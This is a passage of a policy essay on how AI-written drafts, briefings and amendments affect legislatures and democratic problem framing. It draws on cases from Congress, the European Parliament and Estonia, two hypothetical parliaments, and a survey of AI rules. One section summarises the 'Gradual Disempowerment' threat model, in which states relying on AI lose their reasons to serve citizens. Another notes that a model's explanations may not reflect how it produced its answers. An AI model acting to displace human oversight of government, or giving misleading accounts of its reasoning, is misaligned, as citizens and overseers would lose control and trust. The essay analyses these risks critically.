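Wade Ballou, who led the Office from 2016 to 2024, told Politico that AI would miss details such as whether a sum should be a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion or a grant. Suppose Congress wants to help tenants with $1,000 each. A tax credit cuts a tenant's tax bill by $1,000. A deduction cuts her taxable income by that amount, so she saves $120 at a 12% tax rate. If she earns too little to owe income tax, the deduction is worth nothing, and so is the credit unless the law makes it refundable. A grant pays her the full $1,000.

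The wrong category can therefore leave out the poorest tenants. But anyone who knows the bill is supposed to help them and works through one example will find the mistake.

Another error that Politico's sources described is harder to find that way. Some AI drafts define "state" as one of the fifty states, which excludes Washington, DC, and tribal nations from a federal programme. Testing the draft on a tenant in Ohio would not reveal the error. The definition also changes who the problem is about. If a rent programme covers fifty states, the responsible agency will probably collect figures on rents and evictions for only those states. Tenants in DC will then be missing from the next briefing, and it will look as if they had no problem.

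The people this error affects also have little power to correct it. The District of Columbia's delegate in the House cannot vote on the final passage of bills, and tribal nations have no seats of their own. They depend more than others on a drafter who checks the definition from habit, so the loss of experienced lawyers affects them more.

AI drafts also often cite the wrong sections of existing law, according to Ari Hershowitz, a lawyer and technologist whom Politico interviewed. Software can catch many of these mistakes. The House's Comparative Print Suite shows how a bill would change current law, and Engadget reports that it returns an error if it can't determine where a change belongs. That check would not catch a correctly placed definition that leaves out Washington.

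### Do aides learn less when they don't draft?

Politico's sources also said that aides who have AI write their proposals no longer have to "learn the issue as deeply". Their evidence is what they have seen at work. Bhat found that people who write with an assistant spend much of their time judging its suggestions, which is consistent with the sources' claim, but Bhat did not test what those people learned about the subject.

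Burke's 2025 statement supports the claim indirectly. It says the Office teaches staff to understand legislation mainly through drafting, especially when lawyers and aides work on a text together, and that excessive workload already left too little time for this. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) describes how this once worked for tax bills. Ward Hussey, the main tax drafter for much of the postwar period, wrote a bill only after staff had answered his questions about their policy choices, the consequences and other ways to reach the goal.

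But TaxProf Blog also shows that this practice was in decline long before chatbots. In the mid-1990s the House's tax committee began to require bill text before it discussed a proposal, and more proposals came from outside groups. An aide who pasted in a lobbyist's bill in 2010 learned no more from it than an aide who pastes in Claude's draft today. TaxProf Blog even suggests that a chatbot could take over part of Hussey's role if aides used it for a long exchange instead of a single answer. That would help aides who want to be questioned, but those with several bills due within days probably don't.

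Researchers could test this at little cost by asking forty aides to prepare the same bill, half of them with a chatbot, and questioning them all a week later about what the bill does and whom it leaves out.

### Two days to prove a chatbot wrong

A member of the European Parliament asked ChatGPT for legal advice and received a wrong answer. The Parliament's lawyers caught the error, but they needed two days to prove it, according to Alessandro Chiocchetti, the Parliament's secretary-general. The Italian news agency AGI reported his account in *Metsola mette in guardia gli eurodeputati* (2026).

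If the Parliament had ten lawyers who worked only on refutations, 220 days a year, and each refutation took one lawyer two days, they could disprove 1,100 answers a year. That is about one and a half for each of the 720 members, and a member can ask for that many in a few minutes.

Chiocchetti presumably chose a memorable case, and most errors should take less time. TechCentral.ie reports that some AI-written amendments in the Parliament refer to laws that don't exist, and a lawyer can confirm this with a quick search. Refuting a mistaken reading of a real law takes her much longer, because she has to show that no reasonable interpretation supports it.

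The Congressional Research Service, which provides nonpartisan research to Congress, checked AI output before relying on it. Over two years it had six language models write 3,000 summaries of bills, and fewer than 3% met its standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity, according to Legis1. Some of those models must now be out of date, and nobody reported how many human-written summaries would have passed the same test. The Service had the time to run a test and the authority to act on the result, but an aide who needs a bill summarized by the evening has neither and can still get a summary from a chatbot.

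### Sorting four hundred amendments

AI can also help the people who check drafts. According to Stokel-Walker, the Italian Senate says it uses AI to group similar amendments, find overlaps and flag amendments that may be meant only to delay a bill. Chiocchetti wants AI to help the European Parliament handle thousands of amendments.

Suppose the opposition files 400 amendments to a bill on rented homes, and 390 of them make tiny changes to the permitted rent increase just to take up time. One of the other ten changes "the ministry may inspect damp flats" to "the ministry shall inspect damp flats". Without a tool, staff with one evening to read all 400 could easily miss it. A good tool would group the 390 together, leaving staff time for the other ten.

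A tool that groups amendments by wording might file one that changes "may" to "shall" with a dozen harmless changes to the same sentence. Tech Policy Press' *Bots in Congress* uses these two words to show how much a small change can matter in law, since "may" lets the ministry do nothing. Opponents would probably notice the mistake if they could see the groups, because they know why they wrote each amendment. If only the majority's staff see the groups, the mistake could last until the vote.

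Opposition parties file mass amendments to delay a bill, and sometimes a minority has no other way to give newspapers and affected groups a week to read it. By speeding up sorting, the Senate's tool could shorten that week even if it sorted every amendment correctly.

### The casino tax

In Estonia, a member of the public used AI to build a program that looks for mistakes in legislation. The program found a flaw that let online casinos avoid tax, costing the state about €2 million a month, according to Stokel-Walker. Prime Minister Kristen Michal has since encouraged parliament to consider using AI to check bills.

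The state was already losing money at a rate of €24 million a year, so the official reviewers must have missed the flaw. This is the best evidence that AI can strengthen adversarial correction, because one person outside government did work that would once have needed a tax lawyer with a reason to read that bill. But it is a single success, and to judge the program we would also need to know how many false alarms it raised, since each one takes up an official's time just as a bad draft does.

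Such a tool is well suited to finding flaws of this kind. The law was meant to tax casinos and didn't, so the program could compare the text with its purpose. Reading the tax bill would not raise the question of whether the government should have been working on gambling debts instead.

### Officials who trust the machine

A reviewer also has to be willing to disagree with the system. Ruth Fox, director of the Hansard Society, a British research group that studies parliament, told Stokel-Walker that officials recognise the danger of relying too heavily on AI. Recognising the danger may not be enough to prevent it. In the British benefits consultation, reviewers left 73% of Consult's answers unchanged, but we can't tell from that figure whether they agreed with the answers or deferred to the system.

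Experiments can separate the two by giving people the same advice from different sources. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three such experiments in the Netherlands. Participants did not follow an algorithm's advice more readily than a human expert's. In the second experiment, they followed advice from either source more often when it matched stereotypes about a group, a pattern called selective adherence. The third experiment, which used civil servants, did not find this pattern. It took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, and the researchers suspect that the scandal had made officials more careful.

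These experiments concerned advice about individuals, so they apply only loosely to a briefing on rents. But if selective adherence carries over, a ministry that already believes in building more homes will check an AI briefing about a housing shortage less carefully than one about landlords' power, even though the frame it already accepts is the one that most needs a challenge. The results from the Dutch civil servants suggest that a public scandal can change this, at least for a while.

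### Referendums on demand

In some countries, citizens can put a proposal to a vote if they collect enough signatures. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026), David Altman, a political scientist in Chile, argues that AI will make such referendums cheaper and more frequent. He points out that organisers used to need lawyers to write a text that could survive court review, which kept out all but well-organised groups. He expects language models to write such texts in seconds. Other AI tools would direct volunteers to the people most likely to sign and give each voter a personal reason to vote yes. Unions and charities, which need weeks to hold meetings and agree on a position, would be too slow to respond.

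Altman illustrates this with an invented referendum in 2029 and offers no count showing that referendums have become more common. Governments started both of his real examples of rushed votes, in Qatar in 2024 and Hungary in 2025. He also expects AI to produce legal text without amateur errors, which is hard to reconcile with what the House's lawyers have been receiving.

Drafting may also be a small part of a campaign's cost. If a campaign spends €30,000 on lawyers and €500,000 on collecting signatures, free drafting saves it about 6%. In that case, Altman's forecast depends mostly on whether AI makes signatures cheaper to collect, and each signature still has to come from a real voter.

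Errors are harder to correct in a referendum than in a parliament. Voters can only say yes or no, like the residents facing Romer and Rosenthal's school superintendent, so a bad definition in the text usually stays there. Altman would require a pause for public debate before the vote, which would give opponents time to find the error and campaign against it. But a referendum can also put to voters a remedy that every party has ignored. A tenants' union with enough signatures could get a vote on a rent cap even if the ministry's briefing omitted it.

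### Faults that nobody has the job of finding

Most of the checks in these cases worked, but they needed time, and time is what cheap drafts use up.

| Fault | Who was looking for it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Citation of a law that doesn't exist | Parliamentary staff | Found |
| Wrong reading of a real law | The European Parliament's lawyers | Found after two days |
| Wrong legal category, narrow definition of "state" | The US House's drafting lawyers | Found in some drafts, with less time for each |
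| Loophole in a gambling tax | A citizen with an AI tool | Found while it was costing money |
| Remedy or problem missing from the bill | Nobody in particular | Unknown |

The reviewers' instructions don't cover the last fault. Burke describes his Office's mission as helping the House achieve "clear, faithful, and coherent expressions of legislative policies". If an aide brings in a construction bill, a nonpartisan lawyer who follows that mission will improve the bill. Suggesting a rent cap instead is the member's job.

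Hussey's questions came closest to this kind of check, because he asked about alternatives before anyone had a text to defend. When an aide arrives with forty finished pages, the lawyers have less reason to ask about alternatives and less time to consider the answer.

Opponents and affected groups then have to say what is missing, typically at a committee hearing. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that one congressional subcommittee has used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and to help write the questions. If the bill is about construction, the obvious witnesses are builders, planners and mortgage lenders, and a tenants' union may not be on the list. The minority party in the House can call its own witnesses, so it could still invite the union, but its aides may also overlook it if they get their list from the same model.

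## Can a choice be democratic if an AI system framed it?

Suppose the subcommittee forgets the tenants' union. It hears builders, planners and mortgage lenders, and the construction bill passes 60 to 40. Nobody pressured the members, and each could have voted no. Writers on AI and government would judge this vote in at least four ways. Some think such votes are becoming a formality. Others reply that voters never controlled how politicians framed problems, so they lose little to AI. A third group cares mainly about where in the process people use AI. A fourth, the most hopeful, expects AI to let far more citizens help frame problems.

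### The vote survives but matters less

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that citizens influence the state both openly, above all by voting, and because the state can't run without them. It needs people to pay taxes, serve in the army and staff its offices, so any government has a reason to keep them reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues think this second influence may be greater, and that people overlook it because every state so far has depended on its citizens in this way.

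Suppose twelve officials in a housing ministry prepare the briefing on rents. Several of them rent their homes, and one has a sister who lost her flat after she complained about mould. Any of them may object to a draft that mentions only a shortage of homes. Their objections can serve as a democratic safeguard, though nobody designed them as one. If the ministry replaces the twelve with a language model and one supervisor, it saves money and the voting rules stay the same, but the people most likely to bring up evictions no longer see the draft.

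Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which politicians still make the decisions but increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the current law is. People reviewing the systems' work may need more AI to do it. Government could seem to improve, with less crime, less petty corruption and more efficient services. The paper compares such a state with rentier states, which live on oil or similar income and so have less need to listen to the people they would otherwise tax.

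This can happen without any AI system seeking power. Governments adopt AI because it is cheaper and faster, and those that hold back fall behind. Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that the economy, culture and the state will keep each other in check, because influence between them can do harm as easily as good. Tobacco companies, for example, used their money to sway public attitudes and policy. If the state supports people who have lost their work to AI, those people depend on the state when it no longer relies on their taxes.

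This argument requires AI that can replace most human work in government. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this scenario and a similar one, points out that such accounts assume, openly or tacitly, that AI will keep progressing without interruption. The comparison with oil states is also imperfect. Norway was a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. But it still taxes its citizens and needs their work, so we can't infer from its experience what would happen to a state that needed neither their taxes nor their work.

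*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, makes a related argument. It describes seven ways in which AI could weaken institutions even without replacing human work entirely. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell are among the listed authors, though according to a note in the draft, most of those listed do not necessarily endorse every claim.

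One of the seven dangers is that frames narrow when everyone consults similar models. A chatbot gives its framing to one adviser at a time, in private, whereas newspapers frame problems in public, where a competitor can object. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues expect competition to push developers towards more original models for scientific research, but they expect much less of this pressure from government offices, which tend to prefer consistent, low-risk language.

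Buying a model creates another danger, because the government also gets the developer's rules about what the model refuses to do and which framings it treats as legitimate. No elected official wrote those rules, and they affect policy even when the model works as the developer intended. The government can change some of this behaviour with its own instructions or further training, or it can run an open model itself. The danger is greatest where nobody has the skill or authority to do this.

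The draft has little direct evidence from legislatures. It says all seven dangers are already visible to some degree, but the framing experiments it cites mostly concern individual users and the texts they write. It also considers the objection that institutions will adapt to AI as they did to the printing press. It replies that they may have years rather than decades to adapt, and that AI may weaken the institutions themselves.

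### Lobbyists got there first

Organised and wealthy groups have long had more influence over policy than others, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues do not claim that AI created this inequality. People who worry less about AI start from the same point and argue that if lobbyists and think tanks have always framed problems for legislators, a language model only changes who supplies the frame.

American state legislatures offer a baseline for judging how AI systems frame choices. Corporations, trade groups and think tanks write model bills for legislators to introduce as their own. Reporters from the Center for Public Integrity, The Arizona Republic and USA Today spent two years searching for such copies and published their results in 2019. They found that over eight years legislators had introduced at least 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from model bills, and more than 2,100 of them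 became law. The Rural Blog (2019) reports that the search covered nearly 1 million bills from all 50 states and Congress and took the equivalent of 150 computers running nonstop for months.

About 1% of the bills were therefore near-copies, and about a fifth of the copies became law. Outside influence must be greater than this, because the search compared wording and would have missed lobbyists' ideas that legislators put in their own words. Some of the copied bills were harmless or useful. The Daily Beast's *at least 10000 bills copy language pushed by corporations* mentions one that raised the penalties for human trafficking and another that made voting easier for members of the military.

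Against this baseline, a chatbot's draft may not look so bad. Nygård-Hansen made a mild version of the argument when he compared a language model to a communications adviser. A landlords' association wants a particular rent law, while the developer of a general chatbot probably has no view on rents. A legislator with no staff may have to choose between asking a model and asking the association, which already has a bill ready.

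Nobody appears to have measured whether legislators who use AI rely less on lobbyists. Monique Priestley's use of AI to find a Californian precedent suggests they could, although she still consulted an advocacy group. But lobbyists can use the same tools, and an AI system's suggestions may partly come from lobbyists. If legislators in thirty states introduce the same model bill, its text appears thirty times in the public record, and a language model trained on that record might present the bill as the normal way to solve the problem. A legislator who asks for a neutral draft could then receive a trade association's bill without the association's name. Researchers could test this by searching AI drafts for wording from known model bills.

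A developer's influence also reaches further than a lobby group's. The 10,000 copied bills came from many organisations, and a legislator who distrusted one could turn to another. When a developer changes how its model answers questions about housing, the change can take effect on the same day in every office that uses the model, perhaps without anyone intending it. So AI could make legislators less dependent on lobbyists for individual bills but more dependent on a developer to understand whole subjects.

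This defence of AI also compares it with a poor standard. Legislators' dependence on lobbyists was already a reason for reform before AI, so it is a weak reason to accept dependence on AI. Lobbyists' bills also have the advantage that people can discover who wrote them and allow for the author's interests. The National Press Foundation's *Tracking Copycat Bills* describes a tool that lets users check whether wording from one bill has appeared in other states. If a trade association has a language model reword its bill for each of the 50 states, such a search will probably find far fewer copies. The published count of copied bills would then fall even if lobbyists had as much influence as before.

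### Where people use it

In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) argue for keeping language models well away from formal democratic decisions but using them to strengthen the informal public sphere, where people learn about politics, form groups and hold leaders to account. For instance, a model could translate official documents for people who struggle with the national language or arrange social media feeds to discourage extremism.

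They reached this view by reviewing experiments in which language models summarised people's opinions, combined them into joint statements, predicted how people would vote, or moderated discussions. They judged these uses by six democratic values. Three are good in themselves: citizens' equal standing, their authority over those who govern, and the chance to take part in politics. The other three are useful effects of democracy, which gives losers a reason to accept the result, leads people to change their minds when they meet opponents, and draws on what many different people know.

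The most important reason to keep models out of formal decisions is that the losing side needs to be able to accept the result. A member who loses a 60–40 vote can count the votes. But if a language model turns 10,000 submissions into one statement of what the public wants, a tenants' union that dislikes the statement can't retrace how the model produced it. The same request might produce a different statement the next day. Because so much depends on the statement, interest groups also have a motive to manipulate the model.

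This rule is hard to apply to framing, because much framing happens on the border between formal and informal politics. Lazar and Manuali concede in a footnote that no sharp line separates the two. A member of parliament who asks a chatbot about rents is informing herself like any other citizen, but her notes may become a committee briefing the next day. As an important exception to the rule, Lazar and Manuali think language models could eventually help governments summarise consultation responses, if researchers first work out what makes a summary good for democracy. They would hold models to a higher standard than officials, because a model can't be held accountable for its mistakes as an official can, and it can repeat the same mistake in every consultation.

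Some political scientists think this debate pays too much attention to discussion and too little to organised groups. In their view, people work out what their problems are by acting together for years, in unions, parties and movements that have their own interests and compete for power. These lasting groups can also bargain, and try again after losing a vote, which a temporary panel of citizens can't do.

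ISAIAH, a multi-faith organising group in Minnesota, shows that such a group can act together even when its members disagree. Its members include churches, a coalition of 46 Muslim centres and community organisations, and about 500 child-care centres. When the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, the group's progressive Christians were angry, but its Muslim coalition and some rural members supported the ruling. The leaders had met regularly for years, and they kept the group together through difficult talks. A computer-generated statement of the members' average opinion on abortion would hardly have done the same. In 2023 the group helped win a large package of social legislation in a state senate with a majority of one.

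On this view, an AI tool is good for democracy if it strengthens such groups and bad if it helps politicians bypass them. A tenants' union becomes stronger if it uses a model to translate its newsletter into six languages, whereas a ministry that surveys tenants simulated by a model has less reason to meet the union. But the view offers little to tenants who have no union, and organised groups can do great harm, as civic associations did in interwar Germany when they helped the Nazis to power.

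### More people to write the problem down

Enríquez and colleagues are more hopeful about discussion and want more people to be able to take part. Citizens' assemblies typically have only 50 to 200 members, partly because facilitators and venues cost money. Public meetings are open to more people, but they favour those with free time and confidence. A language model could prompt participants to reflect before they answer, summarise thousands of contributions and moderate the discussion, at a small cost per additional person. Enríquez and colleagues want AI to make information easier to access without speeding up deliberation, because people need time to understand their opponents.

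They accept Lazar and Manuali's rule about formal decisions. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, are more willing to bring AI into lawmaking. They have argued that it could help legislators write more detailed laws and leave less for executive agencies to decide. This would increase legislators' authorship of the law if they supplied the details themselves, but by much less if the model supplied them.

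Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe a case from Taiwan that comes close to what the optimists want. In 2024, deepfake advertisements impersonating public figures were spreading on social media. The government brought together 447 randomly selected citizens in 44 online rooms, and an AI system combined their proposals the same day. The citizens treated the advertisements mainly as a problem of how platforms and advertisers behave, rather than of what content to remove. Their proposals included making platforms liable for the fakes and requiring labels on unsigned advertisements. A law passed with support from several parties, and such advertisements fell by 94% within a year.

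The citizens reframed the problem, although the government had chosen the subject. The fall in advertisements suggests that the law worked, but a ministry might have written the same law alone. Audrey Tang, a former digital minister of Taiwan, co-wrote the draft that reports the case.

Lazar and Manuali think open debate usually produces enough proposals, and that the real obstacle for democracy is conflicting interests. That is convincing for rent caps, which tenants and landlords have argued about for decades, but less so for grievances without an advocate, like those of the Springdale schoolmen.

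Another objection is that merging contributions into themes, as Consult does, is already a judgement about the problem. Enríquez and colleagues say that none of the uses they propose requires AI to judge on participants' behalf, but they also warn that summaries written by language models often underrepresent minority views.

### Two parliaments with the same rules

These positions partly talk past each other, because each looks at a different part of the process. Three questions about a particular vote make them easier to compare:

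1. Could a rival framing have reached the vote?
2. Could someone find out how the framing arose?
3. Could the representatives have restated the problem without the system?

The questions also apply to human framing, and the copied state bills don't do especially well on them. A rival framing could reach the vote if another group had a bill and found a sponsor. People could find out where the text came from, but it took reporters two years to do so systematically. A legislator without staff would have struggled to restate the problem without the lobbyist. So legislators' choices can fail all three tests without AI, and using AI doesn't guarantee that they fail.

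Two hypothetical parliaments, Northland and Southland, each have 100 members chosen under the same electoral law. In both, any member may propose a bill or an amendment, and a simple majority decides. They differ only in how they prepare their work.

| Task | Northland | Southland |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting consultation responses | One company's model | Two companies' models, while research staff read a sample themselves |
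| Briefing members | The same model | An independent research service |
| Drafting bills | The same model | Lawyers, with help from a third company's model |

Both parliaments ask the public about rents and receive 10,000 responses. Several hundred are from tenants whose landlords evicted them after they complained about repairs. In Northland, the model files these under "lack of affordable homes". It then writes the briefing from its own summary and drafts a construction bill from the briefing. A member who carefully compares the summary, briefing and bill finds that they agree. The bill passes by 60 votes to 40.

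In Southland, both models also file the evictions under affordable homes, but a researcher reading the sample notices the same story again and again. She reports it, and a committee considers a bill to protect tenants who complain. The chamber debates that bill, votes it down, and passes the same construction bill by the same 60 votes to 40.

**Could a rival framing have reached the vote?** In Southland, a rival framing reached the vote and lost. Northland's rules also allowed one, but somebody had to think of it and find time to write it. A strong tenants' union would probably have done so. With one, Northland might do better on this question than a Southland where tenants have no organisation. This supports the view that organised groups matter most.

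Southland's extra models help less than one might expect because models tend to have similar defaults. Suppose a single model overlooks the evictions 30% of the time, and a second overlooks them in 80% of the cases where the first does. The chance that both miss them is then 0.3 × 0.8, or 24%. If research staff also read the responses themselves, and miss the evictions 30% of the time regardless of what the models do, the chance that everyone misses them falls to about 7%. The second model lowers the risk by 6 percentage points, and the staff lower it by another 17. Most of the staff's contribution disappears if they begin by asking one of the models what to look for.

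Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recommend that governments buy from several providers. This prevents dependence on one company, but on these numbers it is a poor substitute for people with their own sources. It may even make Southland's members too confident by leading them to treat related sources as independent, which Enríquez and colleagues call correlation neglect, while Northland's members know they have heard from only one source.

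**Could someone find out how the framing arose?** Northland may have the advantage here if it keeps good records. An auditor could rerun the sorting with the stored responses and instructions, and probably find the step where the evictions disappeared. Southland's framing came partly from conversations between staff that nobody wrote down, but Southland can call its researcher before a committee and compare her account with her colleagues'. Even with an audit, Northland may never learn why the evictions disappeared. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that a model's explanation of its answer may not match how it produced the answer, and that the developer may protect the details as trade secrets.

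**Could the representatives have restated the problem without the system?** Suppose both parliaments have to switch off their models for a month. Southland's research service works more slowly but can still write a page on why tenants lose their homes. Whether Northland's staff can do the same depends on how long they have used the system. In the first year, most of them still know how to prepare a briefing. By the tenth, many have left and their successors have never written one. Northland could pass this test at first and fail it later, although neither its voting rules nor its software has changed. Kulveit and colleagues fear this kind of slow loss.

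A small legislature that never had researchers has no expertise to lose, since it could hardly have written such a page before it bought the model. For its members, the relevant comparison is between the page and the lobbyist's bill they would otherwise have used.

### Whether good results are enough

Suppose that five years later rents have fallen by 10% in Northland and 4% in Southland, and that voters in both countries are satisfied. Someone who judges governments mainly by results might prefer Northland. Southland's procedure was better, but its extra debate took four months and ended in the same law, so tenants who needed a home during those months gained nothing from it.

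Northland's success mainly serves one of Lazar and Manuali's six values, drawing on what people know. It does nothing for citizens' equal standing, their authority over the government or their chance to take part. Lazar and Manuali note that the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson thinks democracy's value in itself depends on its good effects. On that view, authorship would be worth less in a parliament that governed badly, but good government could not replace it.

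Kulveit and colleagues give a different reason to distrust Northland's success. They think AI-run government could work very well for a time while the state gradually loses its reasons to serve people. A fall in rents after five years is therefore weak evidence that Northland will still serve tenants after thirty.

It is also hard to compare results without relying on somebody's framing. Northland framed its problem as a shortage, so it counts new homes and average rents. Evictions of tenants who complain could double without changing either figure. Southland's researchers know about these evictions and count them, so its record may look worse partly because it measures more. Anyone who defends Northland by its results therefore needs the evicted tenants to have some way to change what the government measures. That would give the tenants back part of the authorship they had lost.

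### Whether a right to reject is enough

Northland's members can vote down any bill, which gives them at least what Pettit calls editorial control. Those who think lobbyists have always framed policy can add that many legislators never had much more control than this. But members can't produce the missing bill against evictions by voting down other bills.

In one experiment that Lazar and Manuali discuss, a language model wrote statements about abortion policy, and 84% of participants said the one assigned to them captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". Lazar and Manuali reply that the participants might have liked other statements even more, and they suspect that people would be harder to please if the stakes were higher. Similarly, the votes of the 60 members who supported Northland's bill showed that they preferred it to the existing law, but not how they would have compared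 it with a bill they never saw.

Even Enríquez and colleagues, who want much more AI in public debate, ask for more than a right to reject. They think a technology violates people's autonomy if it limits their available actions without their knowledge. Northland's briefing fails that standard because its readers don't know that it leaves out the evictions. If members were told that the briefing covered only ways to build more homes, they could ask for other options.

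Optimists can still reasonably reply that a member of Northland's parliament who realises that evictions are the problem can tell the model so in one sentence and have a new bill by the evening. In many parliaments today, she would have to wait weeks for a drafter. AI therefore gives her more power to restate the problem, provided that something leads her to realise what it is. She will soon hear about the evictions if she spends her Fridays talking to tenants in her constituency, but probably not if she spends them reading briefings.

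## Which rules keep problem framing open to the public and its representatives?

In Northland, the evictions could return to the debate only if a member happened to meet an evicted tenant. Parliaments could write rules that make this depend less on luck. Most of their current rules serve other purposes, such as keeping confidential files out of public chatbots, getting members to check facts, and disclosing the use of AI in a text.

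| Rules | Date | Who they apply to | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Parliament, staff rules | April 2024 | Staff | Binding |
| European Parliament, new guidelines | In preparation in November 2026 | Members and staff | Undecided for members |
| Westminster Foundation for Democracy guidelines | July 2024 | Any parliament | Voluntary |
| Inter-Parliamentary Union guidelines | 2024 | Any parliament | Voluntary |
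| Italian Chamber of Deputies, guidelines | Draft of July 2026 | Members and their staff | Recommendations |
| UK Parliament, guidance on generative AI | Issued by 2026 | Members | Advice |
| EU AI Act, labels on some AI-generated text | 2 August 2026 | Organisations that publish it | Law |
| EU AI Act, election systems | 2 December 2027 | Suppliers and users of the systems | Law |

### What parliaments require of members and staff

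European Parliament staff must label AI-assisted work, but elected members can propose an AI-written amendment without disclosing that AI wrote it, according to The Next Web's *The European Parliament is building its own AI*. The staff rule still has some value because officials write many of the documents that members rely on.

The rules for members may change. At the event where the secretary-general described the chatbot's wrong legal advice, the Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, said that people should know when lawmakers have used AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Roberta Metsola warns MEPs that AI cannot replace debate in EU lawmaking*). The administration is preparing guidelines with three principles: be open about AI use, keep sensitive files out of public tools, and check all output. The Parliament may have to amend its rules of procedure to make these guidelines binding on members.

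The Parliament is also building its own platform, EPGenAI Hub, with models from Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. Some models run on the Parliament's own systems and others run outside, and users choose between them based on how sensitive a task is. The Next Web reported that the rollout could begin in September 2026, but in November the Parliament was still working on the platform. The Hub should protect confidential drafts, but it won't change which causes or remedies the models suggest.

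The Italian Chamber's draft comes a little closer to addressing problem framing. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Human oversight and content creators always remaining responsible for content* lists its four rules: keep human control, protect sensitive data, check sources, and disclose AI use that significantly affected material meant for the outside world. A committee began examining the draft on 30 July 2026 and planned to adopt it in September. In Il Sole 24 Ore's interview *Ascani*, the committee's chair, Anna Ascani, said that people should decide what questions to ask these systems. The published accounts describe no procedure for putting this principle into practice.

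Elsewhere the rules are looser. In Canada, a Conservative member told CityNews in September 2026 that her party had no specific rules on using AI for speeches, while the New Democrats were still developing a policy. The two international sets of guidelines mainly address parliaments as institutions. One comes from the Westminster Foundation for Democracy, a British public body that supports parliaments abroad. Franklin De Vrieze, who works there, describes it in *AI integration in lawmaking requires a parliamentary change process* and an earlier post as recommending small pilot projects, audits and openness about AI use. The Inter-Parliamentary Union's summary for members, *Guidelines for AI in Parliaments*, also stresses gradual, well-planned adoption.

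Even a strict rule on AI use can leave problem framing unregulated. In June 2026, Barry Andrews, an Irish member of the European Parliament, circulated a draft AI policy among his party colleagues there. The Irish Times' *Fianna Fáil MEP proposes AI guidelines restricting use in speeches and policy* (2026) reports that the draft would bar members from using AI to write speeches or decide how to vote, but would let them use it to generate "ideas" or policy options. A member could follow this policy and write her own speech on rents, yet take her whole explanation of why rents are high from a chatbot.

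### Simulated voters and the EU AI Act

Apart from its bans, the EU's AI Act imposes its strictest duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. Suppliers must assess the risks of these systems before selling them in the EU. This category includes AI "intended to be used for influencing the outcome of an election or referendum" or how people vote. It excludes systems whose output people are not directly exposed to, such as tools for organising a campaign.

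An amending law of July 2026 postponed these duties for suppliers and users until 2 December 2027. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) adds that the Act will cover a system already on the market by that date only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

The examples of high-risk systems in the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) include systems that target political advertisements, chatbots that campaign for a candidate, and applications that recommend a party to a voter. The draft excludes systems that schedule rallies, analyse donors or select topics for a campaign to focus on. It treats choosing topics as administration or logistics, although this is a large part of setting a party's agenda.

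Simulated voters therefore probably fall outside the high-risk category. Suppose a party asks 10,000 of them about rents, crime and buses, and campaigns on whichever issue scores highest. The party wants to influence the election, but only its staff see the simulation's output, and voters hear only the speeches. The Commission generally excludes tools that parties use in the back office, even though staff are arguably directly exposed to the output. The draft doesn't mention simulated voters by name, and the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

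European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026) recommends including voter analysis when its output feeds directly into activities aimed at voters. This would cover a simulation used to choose the wording of an advertisement. It would probably not cover one that led a party to drop its rent cap, because voters would see nothing as a result.

The Act also doesn't clearly treat AI used in lawmaking as high-risk. Unbias the News' *Is AI becoming democracy's little helper?* contrasts this with the Act's treatment of courts, where a system that helps a judge interpret the law is high-risk. One argument for the difference is that a ruling can put a person in prison, while a bill has to withstand public debate. That argument is weaker when both sides in the debate got their account of the problem from the same model.

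Since August 2026 the Act has also required labels on some AI-generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest. Text that has had human review or editorial oversight is exempt. A ministry can therefore use a model to write a public explanation of its rent bill and publish it without a label, if an official reviews the text and the ministry takes responsibility for it.

### Disclosing the use of AI

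In 2023, according to Unbias the News, councillor Ramiro Rosario of Porto Alegre, Brazil, secretly had ChatGPT write a bill to stop the city charging residents for stolen water meters. The city council passed it unanimously, and he revealed ChatGPT's role a week after it became law. If a disclosure rule had required a label on the bill, like the one on Clyde Vanel's, his colleagues would have known that ChatGPT wrote it and might have read it more carefully.

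But a label on AI-written text shows who produced the words, which may not be who framed the problem.

| | A person writes the text | A model writes the text |
|---|---|---|
| A person supplies the framing | No label | Label |
| A model supplies the framing | No label | Label |

Suppose one adviser asks a chatbot why rents are rising, accepts its answer that there are too few homes, and spends two days writing a briefing on the shortage. Another spends a month talking to tenants, decides that evictions are the problem, and has a model write up her notes. If the rule is that AI-written text must be labelled, only the second adviser has to label her briefing. A member who trusts unlabelled documents more will then place more trust in the briefing whose framing came from the chatbot.

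The Italian draft tests whether AI had a significant impact on preparing the material, which could also cover the first adviser. However, she would decide for herself what is significant, and the rule would not apply to an internal briefing.

Adding an AI label takes seconds but can hurt the author's reputation, which gives people a reason to leave it out. They can also make labels useless by putting them on everything. About 2,100 people in the European Parliament, a fifth of its staff, already use AI every day. TechRadar's *Parliament has not been immune to AI slop* reports that the staff disclaimer reads "AI-assisted", which could mean that a model corrected the punctuation or that it chose the policy problem.

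The evidence that labels protect readers is also weak. Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that warning people about a biased writing assistant did not stop their attitudes from shifting. The law firm Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) makes the more general point that people can learn from a label how a text was made, but not whether it is true or who vouches for it.

### Publishing prompts and rejected options

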